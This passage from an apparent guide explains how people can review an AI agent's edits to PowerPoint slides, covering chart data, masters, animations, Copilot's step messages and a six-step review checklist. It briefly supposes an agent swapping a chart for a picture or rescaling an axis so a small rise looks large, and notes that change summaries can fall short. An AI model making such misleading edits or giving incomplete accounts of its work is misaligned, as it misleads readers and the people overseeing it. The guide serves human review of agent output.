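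- **Chart data.** A PowerPoint chart has its own small data sheet, which the reviewer can compare like any other table. If the agent replaced the chart with a picture, the data is gone.

A change to a chart can mislead readers even when the data stays the same. Suppose sales rose from 92 to 95. With an axis that starts at 0, the second bar is about 3 percent taller than the first. If the agent changes the axis to start at 90, the second bar is two and a half times as tall as the first.

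Slides can also change in ways that a still picture can't show. *Methods And Systems For Comparing Presentation Slide Decks* (Glover, 2011), a patent application, includes animation sequences and slide masters among the things to compare. A master is a template that sets the fonts, colors and logos of many slides, so one edit can alter a whole presentation. The benchmark *PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on more than 800 editing tasks, covering animations and masters as well as text, charts and tables.

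### How presentation agents show their edits

Copilot edits the open presentation directly and is on by default, according to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in PowerPoint*. Topedia's *Copilot in PowerPoint has been enhanced with a new editing mode* reports that Copilot displays a message about each step, and that users can restore an earlier version from the version history. Like any change summary, these messages don't replace comparing the presentation before and after the edits.

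Users should therefore save a copy first, as with a workbook. Microsoft gives the same advice in a notice about a new version of the translation feature, reposted in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, because Copilot may edit the current file. Afterwards, PowerPoint's Compare feature can combine the two files and show the differences. Indezine's *Working with Slides* recommends Compare if there are more than a few changes; otherwise, viewing the files side by side is enough.

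The reviewer can then check the presentation in this order:

1. Match the slides, and account for any that the agent added, deleted, moved or hid.
2. Compare the text and speaker notes, starting with names, dates and figures.
3. Compare each chart's data, then its axes, units and labels.
4. Check the masters for edits that affect many slides.
5. Switch between the old and new version of each slide to find layout problems.
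6. Play the presentation from the beginning, because an animation can cover a figure or reveal it too late.

Nobody seems to have tested how many errors people find in an agent's edits to slides. A team could test its own reviewers by planting a few errors, such as a wrong number in a chart, a changed axis or a missing footnote.
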